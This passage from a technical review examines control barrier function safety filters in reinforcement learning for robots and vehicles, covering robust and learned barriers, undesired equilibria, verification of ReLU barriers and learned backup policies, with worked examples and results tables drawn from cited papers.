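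Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, objected that linear barriers can describe only flat-sided obstacles, that the copied corrections are approximate, and that the learner's objective ignores the filter. Their filter works in continuous time and allows curved barriers. Gaussian processes supply a box D(x) of possible disturbances around the mean estimate, and the condition is

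L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h) − min ∇h·d, over all d in D(x)

The minimum over a box of disturbances is always at a corner, so the filter's quadratic program has to check only a finite number of corners. The safe set is forward invariant if the true disturbance stays in the box and the filter runs fast enough. Training the policy involves recording the executed action and differentiating through the quadratic program.

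They compared this with ordinary filters on a wheeled robot among round obstacles and on a similar line of five cars, with ten training runs each. They report no violations in these experiments. Differentiating through the filter helped little with the robot but a great deal with the cars, where the filter brakes and accelerates abruptly. A learner that treats this abrupt braking and acceleration as part of the environment has to fit a sharp change in the dynamics. The simplest baseline failed to learn a meaningful policy in several runs.

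Emam and colleagues also found that the obstacles present in training leave a mark on the policy. They moved trained policies, with the filter on, to 200 new obstacle layouts and recorded how often each reached its goal:

| Training method | Wheeled robot | Planar quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81% | 87% |
| Ordinary filter | 21% | 34% |
| Differentiable filter | 17% | 52% |
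| Differentiable filter, modular critic | 63% | 69% |

The critics of the filtered learners had assigned low values to the areas around the old obstacles, and the policies avoided those areas even when they were empty. The modular version leaves the filter's future corrections out of the critic's target, so the critic's values come closer to reflecting only the task. This version is the better choice if the obstacles will change, but its policy learns less about avoiding them and relies more on the filter.

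### Removing the filter after training

*CBF-RL* instead aims for a policy that needs no filter after training. On a humanoid robot, noisy state estimates and limited computing power make a runtime filter unattractive. During training, the method uses the closed-form filter and a reward penalty for proposed actions that violate the barrier condition or differ from the filtered action.

The main test is a point that chooses its own velocity and must reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The success rates over 1,000 random layouts were:

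| Training method | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. The second policy had collided during training and could learn from the consequences, while the filter kept the first from doing so. The flat gradient at the wall also keeps a policy from learning these consequences.

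When the policy runs without the filter, nearly all of its safety comes from the penalty. Adding the filter to training raised success in these runs only from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 trials. The gap was wider when random disturbances acted on the motion, at 91.7% with the filter in training and 87.6% without it. The filter helped more clearly during training, where it prevented violations and sped up learning. Even the best policy failed more often when the filter was removed, with its failure rate rising from 1.0% to 7.3%.

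The paper's theorem is for discrete time. If the filter uses a linear gain γ and a time step T, then after n steps

h(n) ≥ (1 − γT)ⁿ h(0) − m/(γT)

where m bounds the error of treating h as linear over one step. For the wall h is linear, so m = 0 and the bound is the sampling rule already derived. The theorem covers only a velocity-controlled point with its filter on, and it requires h to have a continuous gradient. The navigation test uses the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, whose gradient jumps wherever two of them are equally near. For the policy without its filter, the evidence is the benchmark alone.

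The same holds for the humanoid, a Unitree G1. Without a filter, it steered around obstacles even though its velocity command pointed at them. It also climbed steps 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. The paper gives no success rates for these trials.

### Whether filtering costs reward

If the filter stays on, its effect on performance depends on how often it blocks safe actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not reduce long-run performance. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. A perfect filter leaves an action unchanged if the next state is certain to be in Ω, and otherwise replaces it with an action that guarantees this.

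With a perfect filter, the best achievable reward equals the best reward of any safe policy. Every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so filtering cannot lower this optimum. Filtering cannot raise it either, because a policy and its filter together execute only safe actions and therefore form a safe policy. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered problem, because it is another problem of the same kind.

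The theorem applies to discrete time and assumes that every episode starts in Ω, that the system and the filter do not change over time, and that the same filter stays on after training. If the filter is removed after training, the collapse seen in *CBF-RL* can occur. Where the filter intervenes, all proposed actions that it maps to the same action earn the same reward, so a policy that is optimal with the filter can be dangerous without it.

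A barrier filter is usually not perfect. In the wall example with γ = 1, the point takes 4.6 units of time to go from x = 1 to x = 0.01, compared with 0.99 at full speed. If the task rewards a quick arrival, training cannot remove that delay. When the input is held constant for steps of length T, a perfect filter would require only x + Tu ≥ 0, or u ≥ −x/T. This is the zeroing filter with γ = 1/T, the highest gain that sampling allows. If a designer lowers the gain to leave a margin for error, the theorem's premise no longer holds, and the policy may earn less reward.

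The paper's experiments use a backup policy instead of a barrier. This policy serves the same purpose as the backup manoeuvre in the F-16 flights, but it was trained with reinforcement learning. Before the system executes a proposed action, the rollout filter simulates that action followed by the backup policy for a fixed time. If the simulation ends in a known safe state, such as a standstill, the system executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the backup action.

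In the accelerating-point example with brakes of strength 1, suppose the policy always requests an acceleration of −1 and the backup is full braking. Starting from rest at x = 2, with time steps of 0.1, a rollout filter lets the point accelerate until x = 1.02 and then brakes fully. The stopping-distance barrier with γ = 1 first intervenes at x = 1.73. The rollout filter blocks fewer actions, but it replaces each blocked action with the backup instead of correcting it slightly. If the policy keeps proposing the same unsafe action, this can cause chattering, a rapid alternation between the policy's action and the backup.

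The tests used a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, with five training runs per method. In one task the car drove to a goal among pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. The rollout filter had no violations in either task. Another filter, which needed less computation because it relied on a neural network's estimate of whether each state was safe, had some violations but fewer than either of the two unfiltered learners. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as both unfiltered learners. This supports the theorem for nearly perfect filters but provides little evidence about a cautious barrier. The rollout filter's lack of violations also depends on its internal simulation matching the car's real motion.

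### A learned linear model in the barrier condition

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, replace the physical model entirely with one fitted to data. They extend the state with 32 nonlinear functions of it to form a longer vector z, and fit a linear rule

z(next) ≈ Az + Bu

to 10,000 steps of random motion. This is a Koopman model, named after a theory in which nonlinear motion becomes linear once the list of functions is long enough. If h is linear in z, the discrete-time zeroing condition is linear in u and a quadratic program can enforce it:

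h(Az + Bu) ≥ (1 − η)h(z) + ρ

The margin ρ is the 95th percentile of the model's error in h on 2,000 further steps.

The critic learns from the executed action, while the actor's update evaluates the critic at the action proposed before filtering and adds a penalty for violating the barrier condition. The safe set is forward invariant in discrete time if the error never exceeds ρ and the filter uses no slack.

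Neither condition is easy to meet. About one step in twenty exceeds a margin set at the 95th percentile, even on data like those used to set it. A trained policy also visits different states from random motion, a shift that Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge. They calculate that a 98% chance of success over a whole episode, with 1,000 steps and two barriers, would require each margin to fail at most once in 100,000 checks. A sample of 2,000 cannot establish such a small rate.

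The slack is a problem because the filter penalises its square. Suppose the proposed action misses the condition by some amount, and let b be the squared size of the input's effect on h. With a weight of λ on the squared slack, the filter closes only the fraction

2λb/(1 + 2λb)

of the gap and leaves the rest to slack. This fraction is always below 1, so the condition for the guarantee fails whenever the filter intervenes. The shortfall is tiny if inputs strongly affect h. For the quadrotor in the paper, λ is 10,000 and the input's effect is 0.0022, which gives a fraction of about 9%. Cheng and colleagues avoid the problem by penalising the slack itself with a huge weight, which leaves no slack when a solution exists.

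Kushwaha and Biron compared the filter with plain soft actor-critic (SAC), the same learning algorithm without a filter, over three runs per task:

| Task | Margin ρ | Violation rate, plain SAC | Violation rate, filtered | Cost, plain SAC | Cost, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, balancing | 0.0009 | 23% | 0% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Cart and pole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35% | 0% | 28.4 | 23.9 |
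| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 31.4 | 32.3 |
| Walking robot | 0.70 | 78% | 37% | 778 | 66 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 1.78 | 98% | 83% | 979 | 191 |

They conclude that the filter works when ρ is small and fails on both legged robots, where foot impacts make the motion hard to fit with a linear model. The violation rates support this conclusion, but the costs do not. On the cart, the filtered learner's cost is equal or close to that of plain SAC, which violated the limit in 23% to 35% of steps. On the legged robots, plain SAC's cost is exactly its number of violations per 1,000 steps. If the filtered learner's cost is counted the same way, it violated the limit in only 7% and 19% of steps, unless its episodes were much shorter.

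The cart's stated limit is 0.2 metres either side of the centre, so the smaller of its two barriers can never exceed 0.2. However, the paper gives 1.94 as the lowest value of h in the balancing task. The filtered learner's violation rates may therefore refer to a different limit, and the zero rates are weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy.

With η = 0.9, the condition requires a walking robot at h = −7.8 to reach about −0.1 in a single step. No action can achieve this, so the slack variable makes up the shortfall. The paper's explanation of the failures therefore also needs correcting, because it states that any action satisfies the condition once a robot is far outside the safe set.

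The running robot's reward fell from 7,741 to 2,290. On the walking robot, a learner that only adjusted a penalty weight during training had a violation rate of 3% and a slightly higher reward than the filtered learner. A filter can therefore be worse than no filter when the model in the barrier condition is poor.

### Coming to rest behind an obstacle

A filter with a perfect model can still stop a policy from finishing its task. Let a point in the plane move with x' = u, and let the policy k(x) = −x steer it toward a goal at the origin. An obstacle of radius 2 has its centre at (0, 4), so h = ‖x − (0, 4)‖² − 4. A point that starts at (0, 10) heads straight for the obstacle, and the filter slows it until it comes to rest at (0, 6), where it is safe but never reaches the goal.

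Such a resting place is an undesired equilibrium. To find all of them, write the motion under an active filter as

x' = f + gk + λg(L_g h)ᵀ, with λ > 0

At rest x' = 0, and so h' = 0 too. But an active filter holds h' at −α(h), so h must be zero. The undesired equilibria are therefore the boundary states where

f + gk = −λg(L_g h)ᵀ for some λ > 0

For x' = u this reduces to k = −λ∇h, so the policy's velocity points straight into the obstacle. At (0, 6), k = (0, −6) and ∇h = (0, 4), so λ = 1.5. On the near side, at (0, 2), the equation would hold only with λ = −0.5, so the point does not stop there. The wall example is the one-dimensional case, in which the point driven by the learned policy cannot go around the wall.

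Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, derive a similar condition for programs that combine a barrier with a control Lyapunov function. They use the same obstacle and also find an equilibrium at (0, 6). All but one of their plotted trajectories reach the origin, because this equilibrium is unstable. In the example with k(x) = −x, let φ be the angle around the obstacle's centre, measured from (0, 6). A point sliding along the boundary follows

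φ' = 2 sin φ

so any small deviation grows. A point that starts 0.001 radians to one side gets a quarter of the way round in about 3.8 units of time.

A different policy can make the same equilibrium stable. Let k(x) = (−4x₁, −x₂), which corrects sideways errors four times as strongly as forward ones. Without the obstacle, this policy also brings every state to the origin. On the boundary, however,

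φ' = (2 − 3 cos φ) sin φ

which is about −φ for small angles. The policy first returns the point to the vertical axis, and the axis runs through the obstacle. Any point on the boundary within 48 degrees of (0, 6) slides back there and stays. The trap exists whenever the sideways gain is more than three times the forward gain.

Changing the barrier doesn't remove the trap. The gain function has no effect at the boundary, and another formula for h with a nonzero gradient only rescales λ. A reciprocal filter takes the point to the same place, but the point keeps approaching without ever reaching it.

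*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stable undesired equilibria can occur even in convex safe sets, which have no holes, for a large class of policies and filter settings. The paper also shows that filtering can produce limit cycles, in which the state circles for ever, and trajectories that diverge to infinity.

Tan and Dimarogonas describe another kind of equilibrium, which lies inside the safe set and is not caused by the barrier. It appears when the program includes reaching the goal as a soft constraint. For x' = x + u, the state can come to rest anywhere on a circle of radius √(2/p) around the goal, where p is the weight on the soft constraint. The radius is 1.4 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 100. They instead start from a controller that already reaches the goal and use the program only to compute a correction to it. This removes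 the interior equilibria but not all of those on the boundary.

### Training the policy and the filter together

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, adjust the policy so that stable traps disappear. They consider linear systems x' = Ax + Bu with linear policies k(x) = −Kx, and jointly train the matrix K, the slope of a linear gain function, and a weighting matrix that sets the filter's penalty for changing each component of the input. Changing the slope alone cannot remove a trap, but changing the weighting can, because it changes the direction of the filter's correction.

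In each training round, the program simulates the filtered system from 512 random safe starting points and computes

‖x(T)‖² + 0.1∫‖x(t)‖² dt, from t = 0 to t = T

for each run. A run that gets stuck ends far from the goal and scores badly. The program then differentiates the average score through the closed-form filter. The filter deletes the part of the gradient that points into the obstacle but keeps the sideways part, which is the one that can teach the policy to go round.

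An update could also leave the policy unable to reach the goal even without obstacles. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues require the unfiltered system to have a quadratic Lyapunov function under the policy. If the initial policy meets this requirement, their update rule ensures that every later policy does too, so the designer can stop training at any time.

With several obstacles, the filter would need several constraints and would lose its closed form. They therefore merge the barriers h₁, …, h_M into one:

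h = −(1/β) log(e^(−βh₁) + … + e^(−βh_M))

The merged barrier is never larger than the smallest of the M original barriers and is at most (log M)/β below it, so the merged safe set lies inside the original. The paper's largest example has five elliptical obstacles and four walls (M = 9), with β = 5, so the merged barrier can be up to 0.44 below the smallest original barrier.

They tested the method on a point in the plane that chooses its own velocity:

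| Safe set | Undesired equilibria before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of a disc | Two, one of them stable | None observed |
| Outside of one round obstacle | One, stable | One, apparently unstable |
| Five obstacles in a walled area | Four, three of them stable | Only unstable ones |

After training, all the simulated runs reached the goal. The earlier result of Mestres and Cortés implies that this is the best possible outcome for the round obstacle. Safety has the usual continuous-time guarantee for a zeroing barrier, although the simulations move in steps of 0.02. Training is not guaranteed to remove the traps. The theory shows only that training comes close to a point where the score stops improving, and a trap that catches few of the sampled runs would barely affect the score.

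Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear policies to future work, but the equilibrium condition applies to any policy, including a neural network. For a velocity-controlled robot in the plane, a designer can write a program that checks the boundary of each obstacle for points where the policy's velocity is directed straight into the obstacle. If the part of the velocity along the boundary is directed towards such a point from both sides, the robot will get stuck there.

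## Barriers approximated by a learner

So far the designer has supplied the barrier and the learner has learned only the policy. When nobody can specify a suitable barrier, or when the policy should learn the penalty for approaching the boundary, the learner has to approximate the barrier too. A neural network with finite weights has a finite output on any bounded set, so it can't reproduce a reciprocal barrier at the boundary, where the value must be infinite. It can approximate a zeroing barrier everywhere, but the approximation will reach zero slightly away from the true boundary.

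### An infinite cost inside the value function

Cohen and Belta (2020), in *Approximate Optimal Control for Safety-Critical Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, put a reciprocal barrier into the cost that a learner minimises. At each instant the system pays

xᵀQx + R(u) + s(x)/h(x)

The first term penalises distance from a target at the origin. R penalises the input and keeps each of its components between −U and U. The function s switches smoothly between 0 and 1 so that the barrier is on only near the boundary. The value function V*(x) is the lowest total cost from x onwards. It solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation, under which V* falls along the best path at the rate at which cost accumulates.

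If a smooth V* solves this equation, an optimal path that starts where V* is finite stays inside the safe set, because V* never rises along the path and is infinite at the boundary.

A running cost that is infinite at the boundary can still give a finite total cost if the system leaves the boundary quickly enough. Here the input limit prevents that. In the wall example, a point with top speed U that retreats from x to a distance d accumulates a cost of at least (1/U) ln(d/x), which is infinite at x = 0. If the speed were unlimited and R(u) = u², the HJB equation near the wall would give V* a slope of −2/√x, so V* would rise by only 4√d between d and the wall. The optimal policy would still push the point away, at speed 1/√x, but the proof would no longer apply.

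The smoothness assumption is harder to satisfy. Cohen and Belta's simulation has a round obstacle and a target at the origin, and V* is not differentiable at states behind the obstacle where going left and going right are equally good. A smooth V* would yield a locally Lipschitz controller that brings every safe state to the target, but Mestres and Cortés showed that no such controller exists when the unsafe region has a bounded piece, such as this obstacle.

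### What survives when the learner uses a finite cost

The learner can't store an infinite value, so Cohen and Belta approximate V* by

V̂(x) = (a weighted sum of bounded functions) + s(x)/(h(x) + a)

with a > 0. At the boundary the last term is at most 1/a, so V̂ is finite there, and a path can cross the boundary without V̂ becoming infinite.

What remains is a strong but finite push. Suppose that the learned sum has slope w at the wall, so that it pulls the point towards the wall when w > 0. With s = 1, the policy derived from V̂ comes to rest where the two slopes cancel:

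x = 1/√w − a

With w = 4 and a = 0.1, the point rests at 0.4, on the safe side. With the same w and a = 1, it rests at −0.5, beyond the wall. The exact barrier 1/x would hold it at 0.5. In this example the point stays safe only if w is below 1/a², so safety depends on the learned weights. The update rule keeps the weights within fixed limits, so a designer who knew those limits could choose a small enough a. Cohen and Belta don't report the value of a in their simulation.

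Their theorem nevertheless states that C is forward invariant under the learned controller. They omit the proof for lack of space, but the setup suggests its outline. The analysis tracks the total of V*, rather than V̂, and the errors in the weights. If this total stays finite, so does V*, and the state stays inside C. Showing that the total stays finite requires a bound on the difference between V* and the learned sum, and no such bound exists on a region that touches the boundary. The proof therefore needs a closed, bounded region inside the safe set that the state never leaves.

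Mahmud, Nivison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Systems with Parametric Uncertainties* that penalties of this type are superfluous once someone has found a region that already guarantees safety. The proof of safety doesn't need the penalty, but the penalty may still help in practice because it steers the learner towards policies that keep the system away from the boundary.

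In the simulation, the learned controller avoided the obstacle and reached the origin. The quadratic program used for comparison also avoided the obstacle but did not reach the origin in the 25 seconds shown. Cohen and Belta conclude that it can't converge, but with their settings it does converge, slowly. Once the point is near the origin and clear of the obstacle, its distance from the origin shrinks roughly like 1/√(8t).

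### Moving the boundary to infinity

Mahmud and colleagues put the barrier into the coordinates instead of the cost. If a state component x must stay between a < 0 and A > 0, they replace it by

z = log(A(a − x)/(a(A − x)))

For limits of −1 and 1 on x, the transformed variable is z = log((1 + x)/(1 − x)), which is 0 at the centre, about 5.3 at x = 0.99 and infinite at x = 1. The learner then solves an unconstrained problem in z, where its value function can be finite on every bounded region.

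The new coordinates don't make a policy safe. Mahmud and colleagues prove that the original state stays within its limits if the transformed trajectory exists for all time, and they show that this condition can fail. For example, if x' = x + x²u has limits of ±0.5, the policy u = −x gives x' = x − x³. A point that starts at 0.1 then moves toward 1 and passes 0.5 after about 1.7 units of time, when z becomes infinite.

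For the wall, the corresponding coordinate is z = log x, with z' = u/x. The learned policy's u = −1 sends z to minus infinity in finite time, whereas u = −x gives z' = −1, which keeps z finite at all finite times. A small constant error in the learned input would still carry the point through the wall, as the draught did. The transformation multiplies this error by 1/x, so the learner must become more accurate as the point approaches the wall.

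The main theorem is therefore local. The learned controller keeps z bounded if the initial state is close enough, the learning gains are large enough, the data are rich enough, and a fallback controller holds the system in a bounded region until the unknown model parameters are identifiable. The method also handles only separate limits on each state component, so it cannot handle a round obstacle.

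In one simulation, the system had two states and four unknown parameters. It started at (−6.5, 6.5), with each state half a unit from one of its limits, and reached the origin without crossing any limit. The final learned policy had a cost of 71.8, compared with 72.9 for an offline optimizer. For a robot arm with four states, the learned policy had a cost of 95.1 and the optimizer 57.9. Mahmud and colleagues attribute the robot arm gap to the functions they chose, by trial and error, to approximate the value.

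### Logarithmic penalties on averages and values

Some recent training methods apply logarithmic barriers to quantities other than the physical state. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) maximises the expected reward plus η Σ log Vᵢ, where Vᵢ is the margin by which the policy meets constraint i on average. As a margin shrinks, its term dominates the update and pushes the policy away from the limit. This works only if each update is small enough not to jump over the limit, much as an input held constant between samples must not carry the state across the safe set's boundary.

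An average margin can be positive even when some states are unsafe. Suppose the point spends 99% of its time at x = 1 and 1% at x = −0.1, beyond the wall. Its average position is 0.989, and log 0.989 is about −0.01, so the penalty is negligible. A barrier on each state would be undefined for that 1% of the time.

*Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) applies a logarithmic barrier to the inequalities that define a value function. Each training step uses a random sample of states and actions, so it can push the values for unsampled ones to where the logarithm is undefined. The practical version therefore shifts the logarithm by about 10⁻⁶ and uses a steep straight line beyond the boundary. With the natural logarithm, the penalty climbs to about 14, drops to zero at the boundary and rises again along the line. As in Cohen and Belta's method,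 the trainable version of the barrier stays finite at the boundary.

### Training a neural h

*Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) gives two reasons to learn a zeroing barrier from data. Writing one by hand can take a lot of expertise, and designers usually don't know the largest safe set in advance.

A typical training loss has three parts. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, average these penalties over their data:

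- max(0, ε₊ − h) at states labelled safe
- max(0, h + ε₋) at states labelled unsafe
- max(0, ε_c − Γ) at visited states and actions, where Γ is the margin by which the action meets the barrier condition

Training on the labels alone would produce a classifier that doesn't show whether a collision is still avoidable. A simple sensor would label a car's state safe until the moment of impact, even if the car could no longer stop in time. The penalty on Γ lowers h in such a state because no action there keeps h from falling too fast.

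The margins ε₊ and ε₋ keep h from being flat where it changes sign. If a safe sample and an unsafe sample are a distance r apart and both meet their margins, the average slope of h between them must be at least (ε₊ + ε₋)/r. With ε₊ = ε₋ = 0, a function like x³ would classify every sample correctly but have zero slope at the boundary.

Kaypak and colleagues also use a network whose slope can't exceed 1, so a safe and an unsafe sample closer together than ε₊ + ε₋ can't both meet their margins. Since unsafe samples count double in the loss, this conflict tends to move the learned boundary into the safe region. That shift probably contributes to the thin extra margin around obstacles in their plotted barrier.

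### How far an error moves the boundary

Let the learned barrier be ĥ = h + e, where the error e is never larger than ε in size. The learned boundary is where h = −e, so h is between −ε and ε there. Near the true boundary, h changes by about ‖∇h‖ per unit of distance, and the learned boundary is therefore displaced by up to about

ε/‖∇h‖

For an error of 0.01 at the wall, four formulas for the same safe set give:

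| True barrier h | Slope at the wall | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10x | 10 | 0.001 |
| x | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1x | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x³ | 0 | 0.22 |

Multiplying h by ten helps only if the network's error doesn't also grow tenfold. The last row shows another reason for the gradient condition, because the formula would give an infinite displacement there, while the actual displacement is the cube root of 0.01.

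If the learned barrier is 0.01 too high, the zeroing filter brings the point to rest at x = −0.01 whatever the gain. A biased position sensor would have the same effect. A designer who knows a bound ε on the error can use ĥ − ε, which has a safe set inside the true one. This removes a strip up to 2ε/‖∇h‖ wide, and some input must still keep the state inside the smaller set.

The filter also uses the gradient of ĥ, which can be badly wrong even when the value is nearly right. For example, ĥ = x + 0.01 sin(200x) is never more than 0.01 from x, but its slope, 1 + 2cos(200x), ranges from −1 to 3 and is negative over about a third of the positions near the wall. At those positions, moving towards the wall increases ĥ, so the filter passes the policy's −1 unchanged. With continuous updates the point would still stop at x = 0, because ĥ is positive before the wall and zero there. But if the program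 holds each input for 0.1 units of time, a point at x = 0.016 crosses the wall and reaches x = −0.084.

A slope limit of 1 would exclude this function but still allow flat stretches and gentler reversals. It limits how much an error in the state can change h, but keeping the boundary close to its correct position requires a slope that isn't too small.

### Checking the zero level set

A low training loss does not guarantee that the barrier condition holds between the samples, so safety-critical uses need a separate proof. The proof must show that the system stays in the set ĥ ≥ 0, which by Nagumo's theorem requires checking only the states where ĥ = 0. It must also show that this set contains no unsafe state.

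Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, r), as their only nonlinearity. Such a network is linear on each of many regions, so its gradient is constant within each region and its zero level set consists of flat facets. A verifier searches each facet for a state where no allowed input gives ĥ' ≥ 0. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) first uses quickly computed bounds on the network's output to discard regions that the boundary doesn't cross, then performs this search by solving a nonlinear optimization problem for each facet.

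Where facets meet, the gradient doesn't exist and the ordinary form of Nagumo's theorem doesn't apply. A small example shows why a verifier can't skip these edges. Let

ĥ = min(x₁, x₂),  x₁' = u − 0.1,  x₂' = −u − 0.1

A ReLU network can represent this ĥ exactly, as x₂ − max(0, x₂ − x₁). Any u ≥ 0.1 is safe on the facet x₁ = 0, and any u ≤ −0.1 is safe on the facet x₂ = 0, so each facet passes its test. At the corner, u must satisfy both inequalities, which is impossible. Every trajectory eventually leaves the set, wherever it starts, because x₁ + x₂ falls at a rate of 0.2 whatever the input.

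The 2023 method therefore checks the intersections too, using a version of Nagumo's theorem for sets with corners. *SEEV* (2024), which combines training with exact verification, likewise separates counterexamples on the facets from counterexamples at the "hinges" between them. There can be many intersections, because n regions that share a point form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten regions.

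*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) avoids this enumeration for systems with no input left to choose by giving a necessary and sufficient condition that a verifier can check on each region separately. It is plausible that separate checks suffice, because a fixed, continuous velocity field has a single velocity at a corner, which is the limit of the velocities on the adjoining facets. The conflict in the example above arose only because each facet could use a different input.

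### A learned barrier with a learned model

Exact verification needs a model of the system. Kaypak and colleagues start without one: their learner knows neither the dynamics nor the obstacles, and a sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe. It trains h together with several networks that predict the mean and the covariance Σ of the next state. A planner simulates many input sequences, discards those that break the barrier condition, and executes the first input of the best one. The condition is

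h(predicted mean) ≥ 0.95h(now) + √(tr Σ)

The last term allows for random motion and relies on the slope limit of 1. For the wheeled robot, √(tr Σ) is about 0.0013 if the learned covariance matches the simulated noise. Standing still then satisfies the condition only if h is at least 0.026. Where h is smaller, the robot must move away from the learned boundary, which also compensates for small errors in h.

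Prediction errors reduce this margin. If the predicted mean is wrong by at most ε₁ and the predicted spread is too small by at most ε₂, the true system meets the barrier condition whenever the planner's condition holds with at least ε₁ + ε₂ to spare. The training loss favors such a surplus but doesn't guarantee it.

Kaypak and colleagues tested three simulated vehicles on two tasks each, with five trained policies and 200 episodes per policy. Their barrier method had no violations in any task and reached the goal in 98% to 100% of the goal-reaching episodes. The closest competitor used a similar planner with a safety classifier and a large penalty instead of a barrier. It also had no violations in five of the tasks, and it earned more reward than the barrier method in two of those. The barrier's advantage therefore comes largely from the sixth task, in which a car-like vehicle circled between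 two rows of obstacles and the competitor had violations in 10.5% of episodes.

The proven probability bound covers much less than these results. In the plotted episode, which lasts 1,000 steps, the bound is close to zero over a horizon of 25 steps (half a second), but near obstacles it rises for horizons of 40 or 50 steps. The bound also uses the true noise distribution, which the learner doesn't know, and assumes that the learned safe set contains no unsafe states.

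For the vehicle controlled by acceleration, the sensor enlarges each obstacle in proportion to the square of the approach speed. The labels therefore include the stopping distance, and the network doesn't have to learn it. Kaypak and colleagues list this dependence on elaborate sensors as a limitation.

### Barriers that take the action as an input

*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) removes the model from the filter. Its network Q(x, u) evaluates a state and an action together, so the filter doesn't need to predict the next state. In the paper's sign convention, values of zero or less are safe.

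In the version with a guarantee, an expert controller supplies safe trajectories, and a second network q(x) judges states alone. Without errors, the expert's action gives Q ≤ βq(x) for some β below 1, and every action gives q(next) ≤ Q(x, u). Now suppose that each inequality can fail by up to ε, and let

m = 2ε/(1 − β)

If q(x) ≤ m, the expert's action gives Q ≤ βm + ε, so a filter that accepts actions with Q up to βm + ε always has a solution. Any accepted action gives q(next) ≤ βm + 2ε = m, so the state never leaves the set q ≤ m. This set extends beyond q = 0, so the designer tightens the original constraints by m before training.

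In the vehicle simulation by He and colleagues, ε was 0.083 and β was 0.1, so m was 0.18, and they tightened the constraints by 0.2. With β = 0.9, m would have been 1.7 for the same error. How far the boundary moves again depends on the gradient. Tightening by 0.2 moves the outer walls inwards by 0.2. The obstacle constraints use squared distances, so an obstacle of radius 1 grows to radius 1.10, and one of radius 0.3 grows to 0.54.

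He and colleagues checked ε only at the training samples and used a statistical inequality to extend the result to all states. The inequality requires samples that are independent of the trained network, and even with such samples it would limit the share of bad states but not rule them out.

They also trained a version by reinforcement learning, without an expert. It found a larger safe set but has no guarantee, because β is then 1 and m becomes infinite. This is the version in their statistical test, which compared it with a filter built on a learned model and an ordinary learned barrier. The share of 141 runs that met all constraints was:

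| Controller | No filter | Learned model and barrier | State-action barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field without obstacle avoidance | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| Learned policy, no safety penalty | 71% | 79% | 96% |
| Learned policy with safety penalty | 82% | 89% | 100% |

Every run started inside the safe sets of both learned barriers, so each failure under a filter contradicts that filter's certificate. He et al. suggest that errors in the model and in the barrier compound in the middle column. The state-action barrier needs more data because it must cover actions as well as states, and the vehicle violates the constraints while collecting that data.

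### Learning the backup manoeuvre instead

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a backup manoeuvre instead of learning h. The backup set method then simulates this manoeuvre to enlarge a small, certified safe set. The learner is rewarded for reaching the small set safely, and rewarded more for reaching it sooner.

This changes the effect of a learning error. The accelerating point with brakes of strength 1 needs a distance of 0.5 to stop when it approaches the wall at speed 1. A learned barrier that underestimates stopping distances by 20% would allow this speed at a distance of 0.4, and the point would hit the wall at a speed of about 0.45. A learned backup policy that brakes at only 80% of full strength needs a distance of 0.625. The filter detects this in simulation and brakes earlier than necessary, so the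 error shrinks the safe set but doesn't cause a collision.

The guarantee still requires a known, deterministic model, a start inside the enlarged set and a fast enough control rate. When these conditions hold, a better backup policy lets the task policy operate in more states. On a lane-keeping task, the trained backup policy reached the small set from 33% of tested states, up from 23% before training. With a longer simulation, the enlarged set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set on the cross-section Yun and colleagues examined.

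Their harder test was a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop whose top lay half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. Each method had ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes per run:

| Method | Typical position error | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned backup policy | 0.59 m | 100% |
| Hand-designed backup policy | 1.34 m | 100% |
| Filter with a high-order barrier | 3.71 m | 100% |
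| High penalty, no filter | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Low penalty, no filter | 1.00 m | 47.3% |

The high-order barrier did badly because its condition constrains only the thrust, although tilting the aircraft also affects its later altitude. With the high penalty, the aircraft was almost perfectly safe, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres, and it tracked the loop better than with the hand-designed backup. But the penalty does not guarantee safety, and the results with the low penalty show that safety depends heavily on the penalty's weight.

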